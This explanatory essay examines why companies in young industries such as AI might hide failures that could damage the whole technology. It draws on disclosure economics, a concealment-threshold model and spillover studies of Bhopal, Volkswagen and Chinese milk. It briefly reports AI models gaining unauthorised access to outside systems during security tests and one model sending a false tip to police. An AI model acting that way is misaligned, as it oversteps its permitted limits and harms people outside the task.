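# Incentives for young industries to hide failures that could damage the whole technology

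## What does it mean for a young industry to hide failures together?

When a technology is new, customers, regulators and investors tend to judge it as a whole. If one company has a serious failure, its competitors can then lose trust, money and freedom to operate, even if their own products work. This gives companies a possible reason to keep failures quiet, beyond wanting to avoid blame. Driverless cars, gene therapy, commercial spaceflight and artificial intelligence (AI) have all gone through such a period or are still in it.

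A hypothetical case shows how the two reasons differ. Six companies lease robots that lift patients out of hospital beds. One of them, Arden, finds that its robot sometimes loosens its grip when the room lights change suddenly. This has happened once on a ward, when the patient was a few centimetres above the mattress and was not hurt. Only Arden knows about the fault. Its engineers trace it to a vision component that all six companies buy from the same supplier, so the other companies' robots probably have it too.

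Some of Arden's reasons for silence concern only Arden. A recall costs money, the hospital may cancel its lease, and a written account of the fault would help the next patient who sues. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes the same problem for AI developers. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Those details help prevent the next failure, but they are equally useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company has a private incentive to conceal its own failure when disclosure would harm that company.

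Arden has another reason to hide the problem with its grip, and its five rivals share it. Hospitals that hear about the problem may stop leasing lifting robots from any company, and a regulator that is still drafting its rules may make them harsher. The shared incentive to conceal is a company's reason to hide a failure, its own or a rival's, because disclosure would damage the whole industry.

Both incentives favour silence in this case, so Arden's silence would not show which one it acted on. Different facts would separate the two. If only Arden used the faulty component, and hospitals understood this, rivals would pick up Arden's leases after a disclosure. Arden would have a private incentive to conceal the fault, and the industry would have none. Suppose instead that Arden has already repaired its own robots and told its customers, and then sees the fault in a competitor's machine. It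 has nothing of its own left to hide and could win some business by speaking. If it stays quiet because hospitals might give up on lifting robots altogether, it is acting almost entirely on the shared incentive. An observer would still have to rule out other explanations, such as fear of a defamation suit or of the competitor publishing Arden's next fault in return.

If Arden holds a sixth of the market, it bears roughly a sixth of any loss to the market as a whole, and it can act to avoid that share out of self-interest, without any loyalty to the industry. The other five sixths fall on its rivals, and Arden has no obvious reason to care about them. A formal model of the choice has to begin there.

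### Collective legitimacy and spillover

The six companies could together lose collective legitimacy, the acceptance that the public, investors and regulators give to a technology as a whole and on which every company using it depends. The term extends an idea from the sociology of organisations. In 1995 the sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy as a general perception that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms, values and beliefs of a society. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, drops the word "desirable" because it makes legitimacy easy to confuse with reputation and status. The review defines legitimacy as "the perceived appropriateness of an organization to a social system."

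When a company loses legitimacy, people question its right to operate, which they may not do if it just has a poor reputation for being slow, expensive or unlikeable. Deephouse and colleagues argue that most people and institutions will deal only with organisations they regard as legitimate, and that these organisations can go about their business largely unquestioned. They write about single organisations, but expect much of their account to apply to other things whose legitimacy people judge.

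Spillover is the loss or gain that one company's failure causes other companies in the same industry. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, treat an industry's reputation as a commons, a resource that all members draw on and any member can spoil. They explain that outsiders judge companies together partly because firms in one industry tend to use similar technologies and management practices, so people take the conduct of one as typical of the rest. Outsiders also often lack the specialised knowledge to tell the firms apart, or would find it too expensive to acquire. New firms can carry the stigma of predecessors that left the business long ago, and extreme events have too much influence on people's impression of a group.

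If only Arden's robots had the fault, a hospital that cancelled its lease with a careful competitor would be making a mistake, and the competitor could fairly complain that publicity had misled its customers. In the invented case, though, the competitor's robot probably contains the same bad component, so the hospital would be right to worry. Shared silence is hardest to defend when every company's product has the fault, which is also when the industry has the most to lose from disclosure.

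Trouble for one company can also help its rivals. Yue and Ingram cite research on American brewing which found that when one state passed a prohibition law, the number of breweries in neighbouring states grew. When too many of a state's neighbours passed such laws, however, the number of breweries in that state fell, because the legitimacy of brewing itself had come into question. The parallel is loose because these events were laws, not accidents, but it shows how a setback that helps competitors when it is isolated can harm the whole industry when it spreads.

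Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, warned investors in the filing for its first public sale of shares that a serious safety failure in "any frontier AI" could hurt the whole industry's reputation and bring on a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models caused no harm (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day. A company selling shares has to list what might go wrong, and Anthropic's list runs to 93 pages, so the warning is weak evidence of how large the spillover would be. It does show that a leading developer counts other companies' failures among its own risks.

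### What youth adds

Companies in mature industries also hide harms, as the energy company Enron and the food company Parmalat did with fraudulent accounts. But in a young industry, a hidden failure can affect whether anyone will keep buying, funding or permitting the technology.

The usual starting point for this argument is *Fools Rush In* (Aldrich and Fiol, 1994), which argues that new organisations are always vulnerable, especially while their industry is still forming. It separates cognitive legitimacy, which is how far people take a new kind of business for granted, from sociopolitical legitimacy, which is how far the business conforms to recognised principles and accepted rules. Lifting robots would lack both, because patients find them strange and hospitals have no settled rule for what a safe one looks like. The article offers theory without new data, so it gives a reason to expect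 young industries to be fragile but doesn't measure how fragile they are.

Deephouse and colleagues sort organisations into four groups by how secure their standing is. The most secure are those that people accept without thinking, followed by those that someone has recently examined and found proper, those whose standing people debate, and those that people want to see reformed or closed. A food company with a listeria outbreak may fall into the debated group, but its customers question only that company's hygiene and go on buying food. When a robot drops a patient in the early years of lifting robots, people ask whether robots should lift patients at all.

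Each event matters more when an industry's safety record is short. Suppose the six companies have performed 10,000 lifts with no known injury. A single injury raises the visible rate from zero to one in 10,000. In an older industry with ten million lifts and 100 injuries, one more injury would raise the rate by one per cent. Hiding one event therefore helps the young industry's record a good deal, and it deprives the public of a much larger share of the evidence than it would in the older industry.

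Regulators are still deciding on rules for AI. Hoefer recounts that in October 2026 a White House task force on advanced AI put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents to the federal government. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling such incidents. A failure that becomes known before the rules are settled may affect how strict they are for everybody, whereas a failure in a long-regulated industry is usually handled under existing rules.

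Young industries also tend to spend ahead of their income, which depends on other people's confidence in them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, while its customers can cut their usage relatively quickly. Some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere. A sudden loss of confidence would badly hurt such a company, which gives it a motive to hide failures. But investors do not necessarily punish every failure they hear about. The prospectus that disclosed these commitments also disclosed that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, and the share sale that followed in November raised more than $81 billion,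 as Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *AISN #86* (2026).

Some experimental evidence suggests that people fail to tell one AI system from another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly on algorithms in government work such as allocating benefits or detecting fraud. Participants who learned that one algorithm had failed expected another to fail too, and they drew this inference more strongly than from one human official to another. The paper proposes that this happens because people see algorithms as an alien and uniform group. When 300 people rated how far various agents belonged to the same group as themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7, algorithms averaged 1.86 and humans 5.34. The paper adds that the impression of uniformity is probably wrong, since different contractors and agencies build these systems. Because the studies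 compare algorithms with people, they don't show whether the public lumps AI companies together more than it lumps airlines or banks.

### The forms that hiding takes

The opposite of hiding a failure is disclosing it promptly, which means telling those affected, the regulator or the public soon after the company learns of it. Arden could fall short of that in several ways.

- Silence: Arden tells nobody outside the company about the grip.
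- Delay: Arden tells the regulator in the end, but only after it has signed its next large contract.
- Partial truth: Arden reports a "grip anomaly in unusual lighting" and leaves out that a patient was in the machine's arms.
- Not looking: Arden stops recording grip force, or never tests under changing light, so that it has nothing to disclose.
- Keeping quiet about a rival: Arden sees a competitor's robot loosen its grip and mentions it to no one.
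- Pressing for narrow reporting rules: Arden, alone or through a trade association, lobbies for a definition of a reportable event that leaves its own fault out.

Lobbying for narrow rules differs from the other methods because it happens partly in the open and may rest on a good argument. Much of the argument concerns near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are the easiest failures to hide, since they leave no injured person to complain, but knowing about them is valuable for preventing future accidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, holds that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than formal reporting does, and that overly broad triggers for mandatory reporting could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. That may be true, but companies would also want voluntary channels if they preferred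 to decide for themselves which warnings to pass on. According to Hoefer, the think tank GovAI recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses.

Whether an event counts as an incident or a near miss can depend on the definition used. Hoefer explains that the October 2026 federal guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. A near miss is then an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an agent breaks out of its limits but harms nobody, the event is a full incident under the guidance, though it would be a near miss under a definition based on harm.

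A company that does not know about a failure is not necessarily hiding it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that the company detected this only in late September, and the department heard about it in early October. The police objected to a delay of about two months, but for most of that time the company did not know about the tip. One can still ask whether it should have been looking. Ignorance starts to become hiding when a company has reason to suspect a fault and the means to check for it, but does not check because of what it might find.

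Some delays in disclosing a failure protect the public. If Arden's robots had a security hole that let intruders take control of them, publishing the details before a repair existed would show attackers how to exploit it. Arden could justifiably withhold the details while it closed the hole if it told the people who could help with the repair, warned hospitals of any precautions they could take, and published once the repair was in place. The security hole is a less plausible reason for a delay that has no end date or that keeps even the regulator uninformed.

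### Silence without an agreement

Only joint lobbying, of the items on the list, requires companies to talk to one another. Each of the six could find the grip fault in its own laboratory, weigh the recall and the likely reaction of hospitals, and decide to say nothing. An outsider who later discovered all six files might suspect a conspiracy, even though the companies had never discussed the fault. Here, companies hide failures together when their separate decisions to stay silent make the industry's public record look better than its actual record.

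Companies might find it difficult to actually agree to hide failures. Yue and Ingram describe how competition erodes the trust that joint action requires. After a sweatshop was discovered in El Monte in 1995, some Californian clothing companies tried to form an anti-sweatshop alliance with their main competitors, but the competitors suspected another form of backroom competition, and the efforts failed. Young industries do have practice in acting together, though, since they gain acceptance through trade associations, collective marketing and joint lobbying, according to AcaWiki's summary of Aldrich and Fiol's *Fools rush in*. Companies may set up trade associations for ordinary reasons and later use them to agree on what to tell outsiders.

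Companies that decide separately will stay silent as long as each does best by keeping quiet. This becomes less likely once one of them would gain by speaking, as Arden would after repairing its own robots. If Arden still kept quiet, it would be making a sacrifice that benefits its rivals. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that groups struggle to get such sacrifices from members who will share the benefit whether they contribute or not. By this reasoning, the shared incentive should seldom keep a company quiet against its own interest. It should matter more when it adds to a private incentive to stay silent, and an outsider will then have great trouble telling the two incentives apart.

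A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to police one another. The New York Clearing House Association could inspect, punish and expel its member banks, and Yue and Ingram credit it with limiting how far a loss of confidence spread from bank to bank in a panic. Chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care to repair their industry's reputation after the Bhopal disaster, but research that Yue and Ingram cite found that it failed to reduce its members' pollution.

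## When does silence pay a company, and when does it pay the whole industry?

In the simplest economic theory of disclosure, Arden gains nothing by keeping quiet about its robots' grip. If hospitals know that Arden has test results but refuses to show them, they can assume the results are bad and pay less. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or write "at least six" on it, but may not lie. A buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. For the same reason, the buyer should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller foresees this and does best to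 write the true number, however low.

Suppose six robot makers have had zero, one, two, three, four and five grip failures, and hospitals know these totals but not which company had which. If no company publishes its total, hospitals expect 2.5 failures from each. The three companies with fewer than that gain by publishing. The remaining three then average four, so the company with three failures publishes as well. The last two now average 4.5, so the company with four also has a reason to publish. Hospitals can then work out that the only silent company had five.

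Grossman focused mainly on a single seller of a new product, because buyers know little about new products and the seller may have no competitor yet. The result holds in that case and also for qualities that are hard to describe or check, such as how well a car is built. If buyers can see whether the car breaks down, the seller can guarantee to pay for breakdowns, and buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than a full guarantee.

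Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it. The buyer does best to respond with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman then does best to disclose everything. Milgrom admitted that this assumes a lot, since the buyer has to be able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." In a second version, the buyer can take in only some of the data, and the salesman reports the most favourable pieces. A regulator with time to read three of Arden's ten test reports would get the best three, and could conclude only that the other seven were no better than the worst of those.

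### Why companies stay silent anyway

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that a cost of disclosure is enough to keep some bad news hidden, even when investors draw the right conclusion from silence. Suppose a company's true worth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, only the company knows it, and publishing the evidence costs 10. If every company worth less than 20 stays silent, investors value a silent company at 10, the average for that group. A company worth exactly 20 would also be left with 10 after paying to publish, so only companies worth more than 20 gain by publishing. If publishing cost 20, that threshold would rise to 40.

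Disclosing a failure can cost a company more than the expense of writing the report, because competitors or plaintiffs may use the information. Liu-Watts estimated the cost of disclosure from managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings. It found a positive cost for about 20% of the companies that had made at least one forecast, and the median among those with a positive cost was about 2% of assets. Earnings forecasts are much less sensitive than safety failures, so these figures show only that disclosure costs are real for some companies and undetectable for many.

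Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information that would move the share price without changing what the company will earn. One answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has any information. Suppose that publishing is free in the example above, but one company in four has no evidence about its own worth. Informed companies worth less than about 33 can then hide among the uninformed. Half of the silent companies are uninformed and worth 50 on average, and the other half are informed and worth about 17 on average, so investors value each silent company at about 33. If only one company in a hundred lacked evidence, only informed companies worth less than about 9 would stay silent.

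Both explanations fit Arden. Disclosure would lead to a recall, and a hospital that hears nothing about grip failures can't tell whether Arden tested its robots under changing light and found no fault, never ran the test, or hid the result. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, presents a model in which a company withholds less as investors become more likely to know whether it has received information. If hospitals knew that Arden had run a lighting test, they would have more reason to be suspicious when no result appeared.

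The two explanations can lead to opposite predictions. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, found that when disclosure is costly, managers disclose more in a market where shares trade easily than in one where they don't. When investors are unsure whether the manager knows anything, easier trading may instead lead managers to disclose less.

Real audiences are also more trusting than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player could reveal private information to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses, and the informed players predicted their reactions accurately on average. Customers of a young industry get little such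 feedback because they have seen few failures come to light.

A company can go further and avoid finding out. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that American environmental law encourages this. Most of the statutes don't require companies to study the harm they may be causing, and a company that volunteers such information is more likely to face fines and new restrictions than to get credit. A company must report an accidental release of a hazardous substance if it believes the release exceeded a set daily quantity, so a company that doesn't measure its releases may never have to report them. Research into a shared hazard also benefits competitors who paid nothing for it, as would happen if Arden paid to test the component that all six companies buy. Wagner notes exceptions, such as the requirement to test new pesticides for toxicity before selling them. The argument covers only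 American environmental law, but the same incentive arises wherever a company has to report only what it knows.

Each company that declines to test also makes silence slightly safer for companies that tested and found a problem. In the example with free publishing, if half the companies rather than a quarter had no evidence about themselves, the line below which informed companies could hide would rise from 33 to 41.

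### What a shared reputation adds

These models deal with companies that outsiders judge one at a time. The economist Jean Tirole published the standard theory of collective reputation in 1996. According to *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017), Tirole's theory holds that a group's reputation is built from its members' reputations, and that the same group can settle into either low or high corruption. Collective reputation arises when outsiders observe individual behaviour imperfectly, so companies that hide their failures help to keep outsiders judging the industry as a whole.

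Neeman and colleagues compare two firms that sell under separate names with two that share one. Customers see whether recent purchases turned out well, but under the shared name they can't tell which firm supplied them, so each firm is tempted to save on quality and rely on the other's efforts. But a firm with its own name may stop trying once its reputation is excellent, because one more good result adds almost nothing. A shared reputation seldom gets that good, so sharing a name can make firms more careful if they care mostly about the near future. The benefit is greatest where most firms are competent. Where most are incompetent, separate names give the stronger incentive, so a young industry in which few companies have mastered the technology is unlikely to benefit from a shared name.

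*Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects* (Baniak and Grajzl, 2012) models accidents in an industry whose firms share a reputation. Each firm can pay to remove its own risk of an accident, and every accident harms the reputation of all the firms. No firm pays for precautions when this shared damage is slight, all of them do when it is severe, and only some do in between, even though the firms are identical. A shared reputation can make up for weak liability law, but it can also lead firms to spend more on safety than the harm justifies. Everyone in the model sees every accident, so it can't show how a shared reputation affects firms' willingness to disclose them.

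Baniak and Grajzl also assume that each further accident damages the industry more than the one before, because people who have seen one crisis read more into the next. If they are right, a company that has just watched a competitor's accident make the news has more reason to keep its own failure quiet. Other theorists treat an industry's reputation as a "weak link" good, whose level depends on the worst member. When critics accused European chlorine companies of being unsafe, for instance, the companies worked together to restore the whole industry's name. If the worst member sets the level, a modest failure disclosed after a competitor's serious one would do the industry little extra harm.

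### A rule for when to hide

A short calculation brings the private and shared losses together. Suppose a company knows of a failure that nobody else has noticed. It can disclose the failure promptly, or hide it and risk exposed concealment, in which others bring to light a failure that the company hid. The chance of exposure, q, is the probability that a hidden failure comes out anyway. Four losses matter:

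- c is what the company itself loses by prompt disclosure, for example through a recall.
- k is what it loses by exposed concealment, including penalties and the loss of its customers' trust.
- a is what every company in the industry, including this one, loses through spillover after prompt disclosure.
- b is what every company loses through spillover after exposed concealment.

Disclosure costs the company c + a for certain. Hiding costs it k + b with probability q and nothing otherwise, an average of q(k + b). A company that cares only about its average loss therefore hides when

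q < (c + a) / (k + b).

An invented example has five companies, with c = 20, k = 60, a = 10 and b = 25. Without spillover, the company with the failure would compare 20 with 60q and hide the failure if q, the chance of exposure, was below 0.33. With spillover, it compares 30 with 85q, and the threshold rises to 0.35. If the five companies decided as one, they would count the spillover on all of them, 50 after disclosure and 125 after exposure. They would then compare 70 with 185q and hide the failure if q was below 0.38.

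With these numbers, the shared incentive to conceal is weak. It changes the company's decision only when the chance of exposure is between 0.33 and 0.35. If the chance is 0.36, the company would disclose out of self-interest, and the other four companies, which would prefer that it kept quiet, would have to persuade or pay it to do so.

Suppose the public reacts more harshly to a cover-up, so that b is 40 and everything else stays the same. The company then compares 30 with 100q, so its threshold falls to 0.30. The five companies together compare 70 with 260q, so their threshold falls to 0.27.

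| Spillover after exposed concealment | Threshold without spillover | Threshold for one company | Threshold for the five acting as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 25 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| b = 40 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

In the second row, the shared stake favours disclosure. If the chance of exposure is 0.28, the company would hide its failure, but its four competitors would want it to disclose it. An industry body acting for all five would then have a selfish reason to inspect its members and punish concealment, as the New York Clearing House did with its banks.

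The general condition follows from the algebra. Spillover raises the threshold, and so favours silence, only if

a/b > c/k.

The ratio c/k compares the harm to a company from prompt disclosure with the harm from being caught, and a/b makes the same comparison for spillover, the damage to every company. In the first case a/b is 0.40 and c/k is 0.33, so spillover favours silence. In the second a/b is 0.25, so spillover favours disclosure. The two effects cancel when b is 30. The size of the spillover doesn't determine which it favours, because a very large spillover favours disclosure if most of it comes from cover-ups, and a small one can favour silence.

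The threshold with spillover always lies between c/k and a/b, and it moves closer to a/b as the decision includes more companies' losses. The shared incentive for silence could be strong in an industry where the public punishes the technology almost as much for an honest report as for a cover-up. If a were 40 and b were 50, one company's threshold would be 0.55, and the five together would prefer silence up to 0.71. Whether a young industry is like this is an empirical question that depends on how much one company's failure damages the others.

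Events can also shift the ratio. Suppose a competitor's accident has just alarmed the public, so another disclosed failure would cost every company 14 instead of 10, while b stays at 25. The company's threshold rises from 0.35 to 0.40. If the damage from exposed concealment also rose by 40%, taking b to 35, the threshold would barely move.

### A rival that knows

Now suppose one of the other four companies has discovered the failure, as Arden did when it saw the fault in a competitor's machine. This rival would win customers worth 6 whenever the failure came out, whoever revealed it. With b back at 25, if the rival tells, it loses 10 through spillover and gains 6, a net loss of 4. If it stays silent and the failure comes out anyway, it loses 25 and gains 6, a net loss of 19. It tells if 19q is greater than 4, so when q exceeds 4/19, or about 0.21.

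If the company with the failure thought nobody else knew, it would hide the failure at any chance of exposure up to 0.35. Between 0.21 and 0.35, however, the rival would reveal it. A company that realised this would disclose first, since hiding the failure would only add penalties for concealment to its losses. The rival's knowledge could therefore be enough to prompt disclosure. Below 0.21, both companies keep quiet because the rival shares the incentive to conceal.

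This result assumes that the public treats the rival's report as an early warning and that each company loses 10. If people treated it as an exposed cover-up, the rival would lose 19 for certain by telling and 19q on average by waiting, so it would never tell. If the rival expected the other company to retaliate by publishing one of the rival's own faults, and expected to lose a further 5 as a result, it would tell only if q exceeded 9/19, or about 0.47. A rival that stood to gain more than 10 in customers would tell at any chance of exposure, because its gain would outweigh its share of the damage.

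A failure is not necessarily more likely to come out when more rivals know about it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several parties who can each reveal information to the same audience. Under some conditions, when concealing is costly, disclosure by one party encourages the others to disclose. When disclosing is costly instead, each party discloses less if it expects the others to disclose more, so adding potential informants can leave the audience less informed. Rivals who each fear a lawsuit or retaliation might all wait for somebody else to report the failure.

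### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the failure as a single event, but companies have many failures. If a company hides four and each has an independent 0.15 chance of exposure, the chance that at least one comes out is 0.48. The first exposure would probably send investigators looking for the rest. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) make a related criticism of the standard disclosure models, in which a company receives one piece of news and decides once. In practice, a manager deciding whether to reveal something also has to consider what news may arrive later and whether to reveal that too.

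A company can profit from delaying disclosure of a failure even when hiding it permanently would be unprofitable. If it is about to sell shares, it may need only a few weeks of silence. The chance of exposure in those weeks might be 0.05, even if the failure would probably come out within a few years. But disclosing after the sale might still count as concealment, and the buyers could sue, so the company would have to weigh a larger loss against the smaller chance of exposure.

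The rule also treats q, the chance of exposure, as fixed, although it depends partly on how many people know about the failure. If 20 employees know and each has an independent two per cent chance of leaking it, q is 0.33, just below the company's threshold of 0.35. With 25 employees, q is 0.40, and the company should disclose. Regulators and journalists can also raise q by looking harder. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024), in *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, model a manager who must decide whether to disclose before knowing what the news media will report, when the report may be false. They find no equilibrium in which the manager follows a fixed rule, and real companies may be just as hard to predict.

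A company with few assets has less to lose if it is caught. Baniak and Grajzl note that insolvency and legal caps on damages can keep firms from paying for all the harm they do. Suppose the company in the first example is worth only 50. Exposure can't cost it more than that, so it compares 30 with 50q and hides the failure as long as the chance of exposure, q, is below 0.60. A young company with little money and one product may therefore risk staying silent where an established one would not.

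The largest omission is harm to people outside the industry. In the first example, the five companies prefer silence whenever the chance of exposure is below 0.38, but that figure leaves out the patients whom a faulty robot might drop in the meantime. If hiding the fault caused injuries costing an average of 30, and the companies paid none of that, the total cost to everyone would be 185q + 30 for silence and 70 for disclosure. Silence would then be cheaper only if q, the chance of exposure, were below 0.22. If the injuries cost 70 or more, no chance of exposure would be low enough to justify silence.

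## Does one company's failure really damage the others?

Researchers have measured how one company's failure affects its competitors mainly through share prices and sales. The strongest studies cover chemicals, cars and milk, all established industries when the failures happened. Competitors were hurt in each case, sometimes badly, but in some industries a company's failure sends customers to its rivals.

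### Chemical accidents before and after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) examined whether the disaster made chemical companies more vulnerable to one another's accidents. They searched newspapers for accidents at American chemical plants and refineries from 1980 to 2000 and kept 92 that had injured or killed someone. They followed the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each accident and compared them with the prices they would have expected without the accident.

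An average accident, which injured three or four workers, cost the company responsible about 1.4% of its share price, and a further 2.6% if a worker died. Another company in the same branch of the industry lost about 0.15%, plus 0.83% after a death. There were many such competitors, and if all the companies were the same size, five competitors together would lose more after a fatal accident than the company that had it.

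The damage to other companies changed greatly over time. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their value. From 1985 to 1989, it cost them about 1.1%. After 1989, by which time the industry's trade association had begun its Responsible Care programme, the loss was negligible.

The rise after Bhopal fits Baniak and Grajzl's assumption that people who have seen one crisis read more into the next accident. A manager at the chemical company Monsanto complained at the time that "a minor spill becomes front page stuff". The estimate for the years before Bhopal is the least reliable of the three, because only about 4% of the study's observations come from that period.

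The later fall is harder to explain. Safer plants probably didn't cause it, since Responsible Care seems not to have cut its members' pollution. But the programme required companies to tell local people about their plants' risks. The companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. Barnett and King suggest that an accident is less alarming to people who already know what a plant does and what could go wrong there.

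Their data partly support this. After the programme began, accidents at members' plants did less damage to the rest of the industry. But members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident, so investors don't seem to have treated membership as proof of a safer company. The same pattern could appear if members had only become better at public relations.

Barnett and King also tested whether people were just forgetting Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the change. A federal rule that required plants to report their toxic releases, starting in 1987, may also have contributed by making later accidents less surprising. But the rule applied to members and non-members alike, so it doesn't easily explain why the improvement was concentrated in accidents at members' plants.

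If telling people about hazards before an accident reduces spillover, an industry has a selfish reason to do so. The study can't show what happens when a company reports a failure that nobody else had noticed, because newspapers had already covered all 92 accidents.

### Volkswagen and Chinese milk

In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) studied how this affected other German carmakers in the United States. It compared changes in sales between carmakers that were more and less exposed to the scandal, and separately used buyers' choices to estimate how much they valued each vehicle. Because of the scandal, buyers valued the other German makers' vehicles at an average of $2,057 less, which reduced those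 makers' annual sales by 34.6% compared with what they would probably have sold otherwise.

The working paper of the same title, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2019), estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart sold about 105,000 fewer vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. Damage to the reputation of German carmakers caused most of this loss, and a general move away from diesel cars added to it. Some customers who turned away from Volkswagen bought from the other three, which offset part of the loss. The 105,000 figure combines all three effects, whereas the published 34.6% refers to the reputational damage, so the two can't be compared directly.

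Buyers seem to have grouped these companies by nationality. A shared reputation can therefore be limited to part of an industry, and which companies share it may have little to do with which ones have the fault.

In the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, several producers sold milk products containing melamine, an industrial chemical that can make watered-down milk appear rich in protein. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) combined export records with reports from government inspectors, who had also tested some of the innocent companies. Export revenue at the contaminated companies fell by 84% relative to the national trend. The effect on companies not found to be contaminated was 64% as large.

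Companies that passed inspection did no better than uninspected companies. Foreign buyers may not have known which were which, since Chinese newspapers usually printed the full list of contaminated companies and foreign newspapers usually did not. Buyers may also have distrusted the inspectors. Bai and colleagues found less spillover in countries where people were better informed about the companies involved, which supports the first explanation.

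They also found that new companies suffered more from the damaged reputation than established ones. This is the closest any of these results comes to young industries, where nearly every company is new and few have a long record to reassure worried customers. But the new companies in the study sold milk, which people already understood and accepted.

The published version, Bai, Gazze and Wang (2022), also found sizeable spillovers onto uncontaminated companies. One influence it examined was how easily buyers could observe the supply chain. This would matter for the six robot makers too, since a hospital would need to know who supplied each company's vision component to judge whether a competitor's robot was safe.

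The losses in cars and milk look far larger than those in chemicals, but a five-day change in share price can't be compared with a year's sales. If the difference is real, it may be because the car and milk companies had deceived their customers, while the chemical accidents were mostly plain to see. The public may punish an industry much more for exposed deception than for an honest accident, which would give companies a shared reason to favour disclosure. Volkswagen also differs from a company like Arden, because its deception was itself the failure, whereas Arden would be covering up a fault it had never intended.

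A fair comparison would need similar failures in one industry, some reported by the companies themselves and others exposed by outsiders. Without that comparison, these studies can show that spillover occurs, but not whether it gives companies more reason to hide their failures or to disclose them.

### When competitors gain

A passenger who avoids an airline after a crash can often book with another airline on the same route. In 1988 the economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that fatal crashes reduced the share price of the airline involved, though by much less than the full cost of the accident to society. Ten years later, Bosch, Eckard and Singal found that the shares of airlines with many routes in common with the airline that crashed did better than those of airlines with few. One would expect this if some passengers switched to a competitor while others flew less.

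A competitor can therefore gain and lose customers at the same time, and a fairly small change in how many of Arden's customers switch to competitors can decide whether it comes out ahead. Suppose each of the six robot makers leases out 100 robots. After news of Arden's grip fault, hospitals return 30 of Arden's robots, and each of the other five companies loses five leases because some hospitals give up on lifting robots. If 20 of Arden's 30 lost leases go to competitors in equal shares, each competitor gains four leases, for a net loss of one. If all 30 go to competitors, each gains six, for a net gain of one.

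Customers are more likely to switch to a competitor when the fault seems limited to one company. But a drug recall can raise doubts about how other companies make or test their drugs. Barnett and King cite research in which a recall by one pharmaceutical company lowered the value of 50 competitors' shares by 1%. They also cite an estimate that makers of over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion after somebody poisoned Tylenol capsules, even though the poisoner tampered with no other brand. Other brands came in similar packaging, so customers could reasonably fear that those might be poisoned too.

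Barnett and King quote the risk researchers Slovic and Weber, who argue that a train wreck may cause little wider alarm even if it kills many people, because trains are familiar and people understand them. A small accident at a nuclear waste store or a genetics laboratory may cause much more alarm if people see it as a sign of worse to come. By this reasoning, each failure should hurt a young industry more than an old one, but the argument is about how people perceive risk and doesn't measure any company's losses.

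The damage to competitors also depends on where else customers can go. An importer worried about Chinese milk could buy milk from another country, and an American who no longer trusted German cars could buy a Japanese one. Both could find a close substitute outside the group under suspicion. For many air passengers, by contrast, the best substitute for one airline is another airline. A young industry is vulnerable if its customers still remember how they managed without its product. Hospitals could go back to lifting patients with hoists and nurses, which would leave Arden's competitors with few new customers.

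Regulators can override all of this, depending on whether they target one company or the whole industry. If they restrict only one company, its competitors can take its customers. California suspended the driverless-car company Cruise in 2023, for example, but let its rival Waymo continue. Rules for the whole industry hurt every company, however safe its product. Barnett and King cite Superfund, the American toxic-waste cleanup programme. The government couldn't establish which companies had contributed to the waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee. Some governments responded to the melamine scandal by banning all Chinese dairy products.

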